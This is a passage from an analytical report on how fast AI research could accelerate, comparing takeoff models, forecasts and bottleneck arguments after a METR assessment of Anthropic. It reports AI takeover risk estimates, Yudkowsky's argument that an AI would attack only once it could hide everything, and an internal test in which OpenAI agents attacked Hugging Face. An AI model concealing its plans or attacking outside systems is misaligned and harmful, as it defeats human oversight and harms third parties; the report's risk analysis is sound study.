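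The two dates for uplift per index point depend on when the acceleration began. The curve gives December if staff reports of earlier uplift are accurate. If AI gave little help until a year ago, the whole speed-up happened within that year, so the curve is steeper and gives July. Davidson's model applies only if there is a *software intelligence explosion*, a large acceleration driven by better software without more or better chips. In that case, it predicts superintelligence in around a year.

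The February date comes from the group's existing model, keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, AI had already matched the research taste of a median researcher by September. That is hard to accept without further evidence, because staff told METR that AI helps them mainly as an assistant. The remaining simulations were also improbable under the original model. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because its structure is wrong, these simulations may be wrong about 2027 too. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons for the failure but reached no strong conclusion.

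The acceleration would be much less surprising at the bottom of METR's range. If overall progress is running at 1.3x and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, the acceleration due to AI is only about 1.24x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

Lifland and colleagues also filter for an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, which moves the model's forecast later. Those two values allow a rough estimate of the time from 5x to 10x. The extra speed due to AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, a doubling time of about 3.3 months. If it kept growing at that rate, AI progress would reach 5x around July 2027 and 10x about four months later, in November. This estimate rests on only two uncertain values, but four months is more than twice as long as the 2025 forecast implied, even though the starting pace is ahead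 of the scenario.

Except for the filtered model's, the dates in the table are also later than "five months ahead" suggests. In the scenario, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in August 2027, so a five-month lead would put it in March. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a serious possibility.

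### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reaches a similar window with a shorter argument. Better models should raise the roughly tenfold labour uplift that she infers at Anthropic, and faster research would then bring the next models sooner. If acceleration compounds in this way, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes remarks in which she expects that AI that emerged from such a loop could develop new weapons very quickly and easily defeat humanity in a conflict.

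Whether a company can reach superintelligence within a year depends on how steeply the multiplier rises and how much progress is still needed. If the multiplier starts at 2x and doubles every four calendar months, the company makes almost seven years of overall progress at the old pace in one year. With half of baseline progress coming from software, that includes about 12 years' worth of software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimates put the superintelligent AI researcher 23 years of software progress beyond the superhuman coder, and ASI much further still. A year on this path would fall well short, even for a company that already had a superhuman coder. To reach superintelligence in a year, either the gaps must be much smaller than they estimated or each doubling of the multiplier must take less time than the last, as happens when the multiplier doubles with every 12 months'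 worth of progress at the old pace.

Cotra's reasoning about diminishing returns also shows how the compounding could fail. As the easier ideas run out, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at 2x. If new models add only enough help to offset the rising difficulty, progress never reaches 5x.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Cotra had not seen the unredacted version when she wrote her post. Mother Jones reports that she agrees with the report's critics that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

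### Christiano's one-in-three chance

Christiano, who proposed the economic test of takeoff speed in 2018, now says that AI has moved much faster than he expected. He leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he speaks only for himself. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed and skip precautions that would slow them down.

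He is more pessimistic over a longer period. In the lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He adds that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports a particular number, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

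Two recent developments changed his mind about speed. One was AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. He argues that in October 2026 AI produced a surge of mathematical advances that surpassed the previous decade's, and he asks what would happen if machine learning followed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but also attracts far more money and attention. The analogy is still weakest where it matters most for takeoff, because an AI can search for a proof without waiting for a training run, while AI researchers describe waiting for experiments as their main constraint.

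The other development was METR's assessment. In remarks quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano stresses that the pace appears to have doubled even though diminishing returns and limited computing power were already slowing it. Even if the measurement is right, those obstacles could still prevent a fivefold acceleration, because the labour uplift required rises from 9 to 81 when labour and experiment compute count equally.

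Christiano thinks the period available for safety work may already have begun. He wants people to find out urgently whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. He also doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when development starts to go wrong. If they aren't, part of that period would pass before anyone acted.

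These forecasters' views are not independent. They all changed their views in response to the same METR assessment, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it. Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Christiano are married. It also reports that even in the AI safety community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, read the same evidence but changed his view much less. He told Patel that a software intelligence explosion has perhaps a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep producing large gains, each leading to the next, from a fixed supply of chips and data.

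## The view that progress speeds up several-fold and then levels off

Tom Davidson expects AI research to speed up several-fold as AI takes over more of it, so that a few years of progress fit into one. He then expects the pace to drop, because the remaining improvements become so hard to find that even a huge number of AI researchers can't sustain it. His 2023 model of this process covers progress from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. A 2025 model, built with Tom Houlden, covers the period after AI takes over all AI research.

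### The climb to full automation

The 2023 model starts from a guess at the computation needed to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median is 10³⁶ operations, about 300 billion times the largest training run when he wrote. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and more spending narrow this gap. As AI improves, it speeds up all three by helping researchers find better algorithms, helping engineers design chips and attracting investment.

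Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, guesses that when takeoff starts, AI will have automated 20–40% of the cognitive work in AI research and made research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The speedup roughly matches the time saved, since people who hand 40% of their work to AI and spend all their time on the other 60% finish about 1.7 times as fast.

AI speeds up progress more as it takes over more tasks. In the results Open Philanthropy published, Davidson's best-guess inputs give a takeoff of about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research or economic growth, and about 5 years if it does contribute. When he varies the inputs at random, the median falls to about 3 years. The median is lower because AGI may be easier to build than he thinks, which would leave less progress to make during takeoff, and because AI research may be easier to automate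 than the rest of the economy.

Most of the speed-up comes late. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give median software doubling times of 2.9 years at ten years before full automation, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.2 years at one year before. Between the last two points, software progress goes from 2.4 times to about 15 times its pace at ten years before. The software multiplier would probably rise from 5 to 10 in a few months.

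Takeoff time depends most on how much harder it is to build AI for all cognitive tasks than for a fifth of them. The human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and a model three times larger needs about ten times the computation to train. If an AI at the chimpanzee's level couldn't do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, ten times the computation might be enough to go from a fifth to all of them. But AI is much better suited to some tasks than others, such as those with plenty of training data or easily checked answers, so it might do a fifth of tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson points out that we may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating all of it.

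These were his probabilities in 2023, assuming AGI arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI is easier to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff takes longer in AI research because it starts earlier, when AI can do a fifth of research work but less than a fifth of other work. The last column assumes a median training requirement of 10³¹ operations, rather than his own median of 10³⁶.

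Davidson's dates have since moved much earlier. His 2023 model gave a median of 2043 for AGI, and he thought AGI unlikely by 2030. The toy model of his that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026 has a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion. He has also changed his estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency doubles, from about once a year in 2023 to about every six months in 2025. He argues that takeoff is faster if AI is easier to build. The last column is therefore probably closer than the first to what the 2023 model would give today.

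### After AI takes over the research

The model that Davidson and Houlden published with Forethought covers the period after AGI, which Davidson did not focus on in 2023. It starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold while the number of chips stays fixed. In this scenario, nobody pauses to understand the new AI models or to check that they are safe.

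Under the square-root rule for labour and compute, 900 times the labour would produce 30 times the software progress. Davidson and Houlden's version of the rule gives 15 times, because copies working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, but having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have found many of the easy improvements.

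If chips are held fixed and software supplies half of progress at the baseline rate, a software multiplier of 8 makes overall progress 4 times as fast as the baseline. When the starting multiplier is drawn at random from the paper's range, overall progress on the first day is at least 5 times the baseline rate in about two-fifths of draws, and at least 10 times in about one-sixth.

Whether the pace then rises or falls depends on the return parameter r, for which their median is 1.2. They count software as having doubled when it has improved by as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would improve it, which recently took about three months. The length of each doubling follows from the one before:

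next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel multiplies the pace by 2^p, and the median value of p is 0.3. The exponent is negative if r is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and positive if r is below 1, so each takes longer.

Davidson and Houlden then assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software can improve no further. Progress stops accelerating well before that ceiling, when r drops below 1. Measured in doublings, this happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and three-fifths of the way if it starts at 2.5.

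### How far software can improve

The ceiling is the model's least certain input. Some ceiling must exist, because no program could make a pocket calculator reason like an expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate it by comparing AI training with human learning.

A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over 30 years of learning. If a company uses 10²⁸ operations to train the AI that automates its research, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as that training. The range considered is 100 to a million times.

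Human learning has limits that AI could avoid. If the rules for training language models apply to brains, a human brain gets far too little data for its size, which makes its learning 10 to 100,000 times less efficient than it could be. People spend only part of their lives learning what their job requires, and much of the material they learn from is poor. The brain must also fit its wiring into a skull and, unlike AI models, can't use the same connections in several places at once. Multiplying these factors, with allowances for better learning algorithms, differences between people and faster communication between copies, gives a total gain of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap.

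Together, the two steps leave room for software to become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate. The biggest past improvement they cite is a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Even their lowest estimate of the room left, a millionfold, is ten thousand times as large as that gain. The largest single item in the estimate also applies a rule about language models to the brain, which may not follow it.

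They also admit that the assumption that r falls steadily could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen quickly while the ceiling is still far off, or hold up until software has almost reached it.

### The probabilities, and one run in numbers

In Forethought's simulations, at least three years of overall AI progress fit into one year 57% of the time and into four months 41% of the time. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. At least ten years of progress fit into one year 18% of the time and into four months 12% of the time. Davidson and Houlden trust at most the first digit of these percentages. They see a roughly 20% chance that the intelligence explosion will be faster than the central forecast behind *AI 2027*.

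In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, but the chance of ten years in one rises to 32%. This version starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling because researchers have used up fewer ideas by that earlier date.

The table shows three runs of their formula. All three use a starting software multiplier of 8, a p of 0.3 and a ceiling 44 doublings away. They differ only in the starting value of r.

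| Starting r | Highest overall pace | Time above 5x | Time above 10x | Time to make 24 baseline months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4x, at the start | none | none | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 4.7x, after almost 3 months | none | none | 5.5 months |
| 2.5 | 36x, after 3.5 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 2.9 months |

When r starts at 2.5, the first doubling of software takes 11 days. The pace of progress passes 5x after three weeks and 10x after two months. At its peak, software doubles in just over a day. Then r falls below 1, and the pace drops below 10x at 4.1 months and below 5x at 4.5 months. By then the company has made about five years of overall progress. Under Davidson and Houlden's distribution, r has about a one-in-six chance of starting at 2.5 or higher.

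The median run never reaches 5x with chips fixed. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, the run spends about two months just above 5x, and the windows in the last column become roughly 10, 5 and 3 months.

The height of the peak is much less certain than these times. Davidson and Houlden convert the median ceiling of 11 years of progress into 44 doublings, at four a year. But they also assume that software alone doubled four times a year and supplied only half of progress, so 11 years of overall progress should be 88 doublings. Their 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year also seems to require the larger conversion, because the smaller one allows at most 64 doublings, which is only eight years of progress at eight doublings a year. With 88 doublings, the fastest run passes 5x and 10x at almost the same times and still drops below 10x after about four months, but it peaks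 at around 300x.

Progress levels off too late to add much time for safety work. The median run stays above 4x for five months, so 24 baseline months of progress pass almost as quickly as they would at a constant 5x. A safeguard that takes a year to build is late unless r starts below 1, which Davidson and Houlden consider about 40% likely. In the table's run with an r of 0.7, the safeguard is ready in time if chips stay fixed, but about a month and a half late if training compute keeps growing.

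Other technology could keep advancing quickly after progress in AI software slows down, since the AI systems doing the research could turn to other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human decision-making would not speed up to match. To illustrate this, they imagine the last hundred years with the same inventions but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

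### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano argued that people would have years of very visible warning before anyone built an incredibly capable AI. He reasoned that someone would build a slightly worse AI first, because worse versions of things are easier to make. That AI would affect economic growth and military power nearly as much, so the most capable AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

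If takeoff is slow by his economic test, at least four years of extraordinary growth come first, which is long enough to build several safeguards one after another if each takes a year. In the median run above, progress that would take 24 months at the baseline rate takes less than half a year.

Davidson also expects continuous progress, but some of his simulated takeoffs count as fast by Christiano's test. He estimated a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to world output, which corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks. Christiano now thinks that superintelligence could arrive within a year.

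Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the argument from weaker versions in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that a slightly worse AI will come first but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. In his view, an AI would attack only if it could hide everything it was doing, not just 95% of it, so people would not see a smaller attack first. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

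Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that AI's usefulness should improve more smoothly because developers select for it, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change to a design can bring many new abilities at once. Davidson tentatively estimated a 6% chance of a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

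METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed. This somewhat supports Christiano's view, because AI that mainly assists human researchers already appears to have sped up research. But it doesn't show that economic growth will give a similar warning.

### Whether the burst would last

Sceptics of a software explosion argue that it would end much sooner. Forethought cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that it would last for more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms. At the pace Davidson and Houlden assume, a tenfold gain in training efficiency used to take about 20 months. At 8 times that pace, it would take two and a half months and provide only 10 baseline months of overall progress. If the pace then returned to the baseline rate, the remaining 14 baseline months of progress would take 14 months. The window would last about 16 months instead of five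 and a half, which is long enough to finish a safeguard that takes a year.

Davidson and Houlden think a burst would probably improve software by several orders of magnitude. Human learning shows that far more efficient training is possible, and they had already lowered their estimate of r to allow for a fixed number of chips. But finding more efficient methods might take AI researchers more experiments than their chips can run. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns could worsen early for this reason, in which case the burst could end about as soon as Erdil and Barnett expect.

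## The view that bottlenecks keep acceleration small

Davidson expects a burst of much faster progress before returns fall. Some economists, AI researchers and technology writers doubt that the burst will be large, because AI speeds up only some parts of research.

### Work that AI can't speed up

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computers in 1967, gives the basic arithmetic. If a share f of the original work can't go any faster, and AI does the rest k times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by

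1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

If AI can't speed up a fraction f of research work, the overall speedup stays below 1/f, however fast AI does the rest. Research can therefore go five times as fast only if that fraction was less than 20% of the original total, and ten times as fast only if it was less than 10%. If it was 10%, AI has to do the other 90% nine times as fast for research to go five times as fast, and the work AI can't speed up then takes half of the total time.

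The thresholds are stricter for overall progress. If software supplies half of progress, as assumed earlier, software progress must be 9x faster to make overall progress 5x faster, and 19x faster to make it 10x faster. The share of software work that AI can't speed up must therefore be below about 11% for 5x and 5% for 10x.

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is compatible with a ceiling not far above the current pace. For example, if AI couldn't speed up a quarter of the research but did the rest nine times as fast, software progress would triple, which would double overall progress. If AI then did the other three-quarters instantly, software progress would be four times as fast as the baseline, and overall progress only 2.5 times as fast.

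Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. Charles Jones and his co-authors treat production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so output depends mostly on the "weak links", the tasks that have improved least. Computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than clerks did, but the economy hasn't grown in proportion because it needs many other things too. As a task gets cheaper, it makes up a smaller share of total cost, so improving it further matters less.

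Amdahl's law is a special case of the earlier formula for combining labour and compute, with ρ set to −1 and compute held fixed. Other values of ρ give very different ceilings. If one task has a weight of 10% and everything else becomes infinitely fast, output rises tenfold at ρ = −1, a hundredfold at −0.5 and only about threefold at −2. The ceiling therefore depends both on how much work AI can't speed up and on how far extra effort elsewhere can make up for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that labour replaces compute easily in one model of AI research and poorly in another.

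One reply, from Kokotajlo and Lifland, is that AI can also change which work gets done. AI can also speed up a task without being better at it than people, for example by thinking as well as a human researcher but 30 times as fast. The limits are then the work that AI does badly at any speed and the wait for things like training runs.

AI can already learn some of the work that people expected to keep. The management professor Ethan Mollick predicted that people would need to design how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) divide up work, much as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (One Useful Thing), he writes that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too.

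Amdahl's formula also shows that uneven speed-ups can add up to a large acceleration. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, research goes 1.8 times as fast. If it does three-quarters of the work ten times as fast, research goes 3.1 times as fast, and at nine-tenths it goes 5.3 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. We'd therefore expect a modest acceleration today whether AI is about to take over those tasks or will be unable to do them for years.

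### Naam's case that the feedback loop is too weak

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam made a more empirical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. (This range is unrelated to the five-fold and ten-fold accelerations that this report examines.) He still expects AI to advance very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

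A simple model helps compare his estimate with METR's. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to further improvements worth a fifth as much, those lead to others worth a fifth as much again, and so on. The total is then 1.25 times the original improvement. If the fraction is a tenth instead, the total is about 1.11 times. The loop sustains itself only when each improvement leads to others worth at least as much as itself.

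If Naam's estimate works roughly like this, AI's feedback speeds up progress by 11–25%. METR's central figures suggest a larger effect. An acceleration of 1.7x means that each improvement leads to others worth about 40% as much, compared with 10–20% in Naam's estimate, though this is still well short of self-sustaining. At the low end of METR's range, an acceleration of about 1.24x, the figure is close to 20%, which agrees with Naam's estimate.

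The loop may also get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. In a July analysis of the economics of recursive self-improvement, METR (2026) broke the feedback loop into separate effects and found that the most uncertain was how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. METR described several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and of computing power for training, experiments and running the models, but it couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

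Naam's most direct evidence is OpenAI's data on how often its models finished internal research tasks without human help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that length was about the same in July as over the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding tasks, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate at tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have the same success rate at tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as the figure for real research. He grants that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks that can't explain so large a gap.

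Errors on short tasks accumulate over a long project. If an eight-hour project consists of 32 consecutive 15-minute tasks, each with an 86% chance of success, and nobody corrects any mistakes, the chance of completing the whole project successfully is below 1%. Naam also points to a graph from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

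AI can still speed up research a good deal as an assistant, because a researcher who checks its work every few minutes catches mistakes before they spread. But checking takes time, and if people have to look at every 15 minutes of work, their attention soon limits the pace. OpenAI's data are therefore better evidence against a 5x acceleration than against the 2x that METR estimated. McCandlish, in remarks printed by ETV Bharat, accepts METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but says METR still thinks the pace could accelerate further by default. Mowshowitz quotes METR as seeing some signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon, which would make human attention less of a limit.

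### Whether more AI workers help

Much of the case for rapid takeoff rests on a company's ability to run a very large number of AI researchers at once. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the extra workers add little. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. The comparison may understate the AI's contribution, because a shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments however good the ideas are, and the count doesn't show whether researchers chose better experiments.

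Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. Under a power law, output grows as the input raised to some power below 1. If the power is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and if it is 0.2, it takes 32 times. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each doubling of the input adds only a fixed amount of output. Naam thinks teams of agents working on hard problems get logarithmic returns or less.

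Better software lets the same chips run more agents. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of software efficiency adds a fixed amount of research. If each doubling also requires a fixed percentage more research than the last, the research needed eventually outgrows the research available, and the feedback loop slows. How soon that happens depends on the size of these two increases, and a company could pass a five-fold acceleration first.

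His criticism applies more strongly to some models than to others. He cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the median case of Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of researchers speeds up software progress by only 23%.

In experiments, teams of AI agents did better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 controlled experiments that varied how agents coordinated while keeping their prompts, tools and token budgets the same. On financial analysis, which splits into independent parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each action changes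 what the next one can do, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. AI research includes both kinds of work. Agents can search through many settings for a training run in parallel, but they can't design the follow-up to an experiment before the result comes in.

Developers have since begun to train agents to work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. In September, the company reported that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. That is far from what one would expect from the Minecraft results, though a single success doesn't show how much adding the ten-thousandth agent helped.

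Naam's last argument is that the overall trend showed no acceleration. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. But Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress without AI contributing to AI research, so the finding weakens Naam's claim about the trend more than his claim about the feedback loop. Public models also lag behind those inside companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models now rule that out.

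### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but argue that each unit of progress costs more than the last. According to the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, they compare progress with research spending and estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

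Economists often study this through research productivity, which is the rate of progress divided by the effort behind it. If progress doubles while research effort quadruples, research productivity halves even though progress has accelerated. If the same pattern continued, a five-fold acceleration would take 25 times the original effort, and a ten-fold acceleration would take 100 times. Naam makes a related point about Anthropic, which reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace. Some of the help from AI may only be offsetting the rising difficulty.

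However, an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, where r is 1.2, each doubling of software takes more research than the last, but the doublings still come faster because the number of AI researchers grows quickly enough. Garicano and Imas would need to show that the difficulty grows faster than AI's ability to overcome it. Evidence that human-led research has become more expensive can't establish that by itself.

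Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, identify two feedback loops that could offset diminishing returns. Progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. The second loop may be too slow to affect a rise from 5x to 10x that takes only months, because new income has to be turned into chips and data centres before it can speed up research.

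Adding resources may also have less effect as projects grow. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that adding agents and computing power will bring more repetition and loss. The post borrows the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence.

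### Learning from the world

Even fast research might not produce an AI that is good at everything. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training material most easily where checking answers takes little effort. It can write many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose solutions are correct and train on those. Nobody can check a business strategy or a medical treatment that way. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at solving problems requires a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, expensive interaction with the real world.

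The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research itself is closer to mathematics, because researchers can check whether a change improved a model. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, since today's AI already works at around ten times human speed and doesn't stop for nights and weekends. By the square-root rule used earlier, a 50-fold labour uplift would raise the overall pace of progress to about 4x, before counting additional copies of the automated researcher.

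Patel's reply makes rapid progress in AI research more plausible, but it doesn't show that the resulting AI would be equally good at running a company or treating patients. This is only partly reassuring for safety. It is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer network worked, so AI could become dangerously good at hacking long before it is generally competent. Naam himself expects narrow superintelligence in mathematics and parts of programming.

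### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest argument for a slow transition. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over decades. They distinguish three stages, which are the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because the large gains came only after owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Where mistakes can kill people, safety rules slow adoption further.

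On this view, a laboratory could make discoveries ten times as fast while hospitals, courts and factories changed at their usual pace. Noahpinion makes a similar point about the present, noting that AI has overtaken people at task after task but the world looks much the same apart from a boom in data centres.

Slow diffusion can speed up. Noahpinion cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines which found that once the technology was useful enough to be worth its cost, adoption raised productivity quickly and finished fairly soon. If AI becomes worth its cost in many industries at about the same time, institutions could have much less time than the history of electricity suggests.

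Slow diffusion also doesn't protect against a dangerous model that has never left the company. In July 2026, during an internal test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack didn't depend on any hospital or factory adopting AI first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations can limit such risks by restricting what AI systems may access and by monitoring them, as they do with other hazardous technology. That may well work, but someone has to install the restrictions before the capability exists, so the time available depends on how fast AI advances inside the company.

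### Who changed their mind

METR's November assessment led some people to change their forecasts a lot. Mowshowitz lists Lifland, Kokotajlo, Christiano and Patel among them. Patel had earlier argued that an intelligence explosion would depend on AI working throughout the economy. Mowshowitz says METR's own team was also surprised, since it hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

Erdil changed his view much less. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball names two other sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Ball works at OpenAI but writes for Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity. He reports doubts that METR's public evidence is rigorous enough, partly because of Anthropic's redactions, and the objection that spending on computing power is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. It is unclear whether Naam, Garicano, Imas, Narayanan or Kapoor have changed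 their minds.

Ball distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as when blacksmiths used iron tools to make iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor alone. Ball finds ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies but almost none of strong recursion. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Ball notes that AI also uses computing power to write code, design experiments and produce training data, and that companies have enormously increased this use. He concludes that the available capital limits how fast recursion can proceed, but not that the acceleration will stay small. He writes that weak recursion alone could make AI advance faster over the next year or so than ever before.

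### The window if acceleration stays small

If a gap would last 24 months at the baseline pace, a steady 1.25x acceleration, the upper figure from the simple picture of Naam's estimate, would shorten it to about 19 months. A steady 2.5x, the ceiling in the Amdahl example, would shorten it to 9.6 months. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready about seven months early at 1.25x and more than two months late at 2.5x. Even if acceleration never reaches 5x, safety work that starts at the warning sign may not finish in time.

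People who hold this view want to use the time in different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning stronger defences and institutions that help society absorb failures it didn't predict. They oppose drastic restrictions justified by speculative scenarios. Naam mainly asks for better data on how much AI contributes to research. Ball supports placing outside evaluators in the largest companies, auditing those companies' safety practices, strong cybersecurity and public disclosure of incidents in which AI escapes control. He also wants laws that require people to keep practical control over AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because companies need capable AI to monitor their agents and do safety research.

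## What has been measured inside AI companies

Only AI companies' own records can show in detail how much AI already speeds up AI research, and the companies rarely let outsiders see them. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to a large part of its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything would soon limit it.

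METR usually has much less evidence. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, with ten business days of access and five tasks. One task was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

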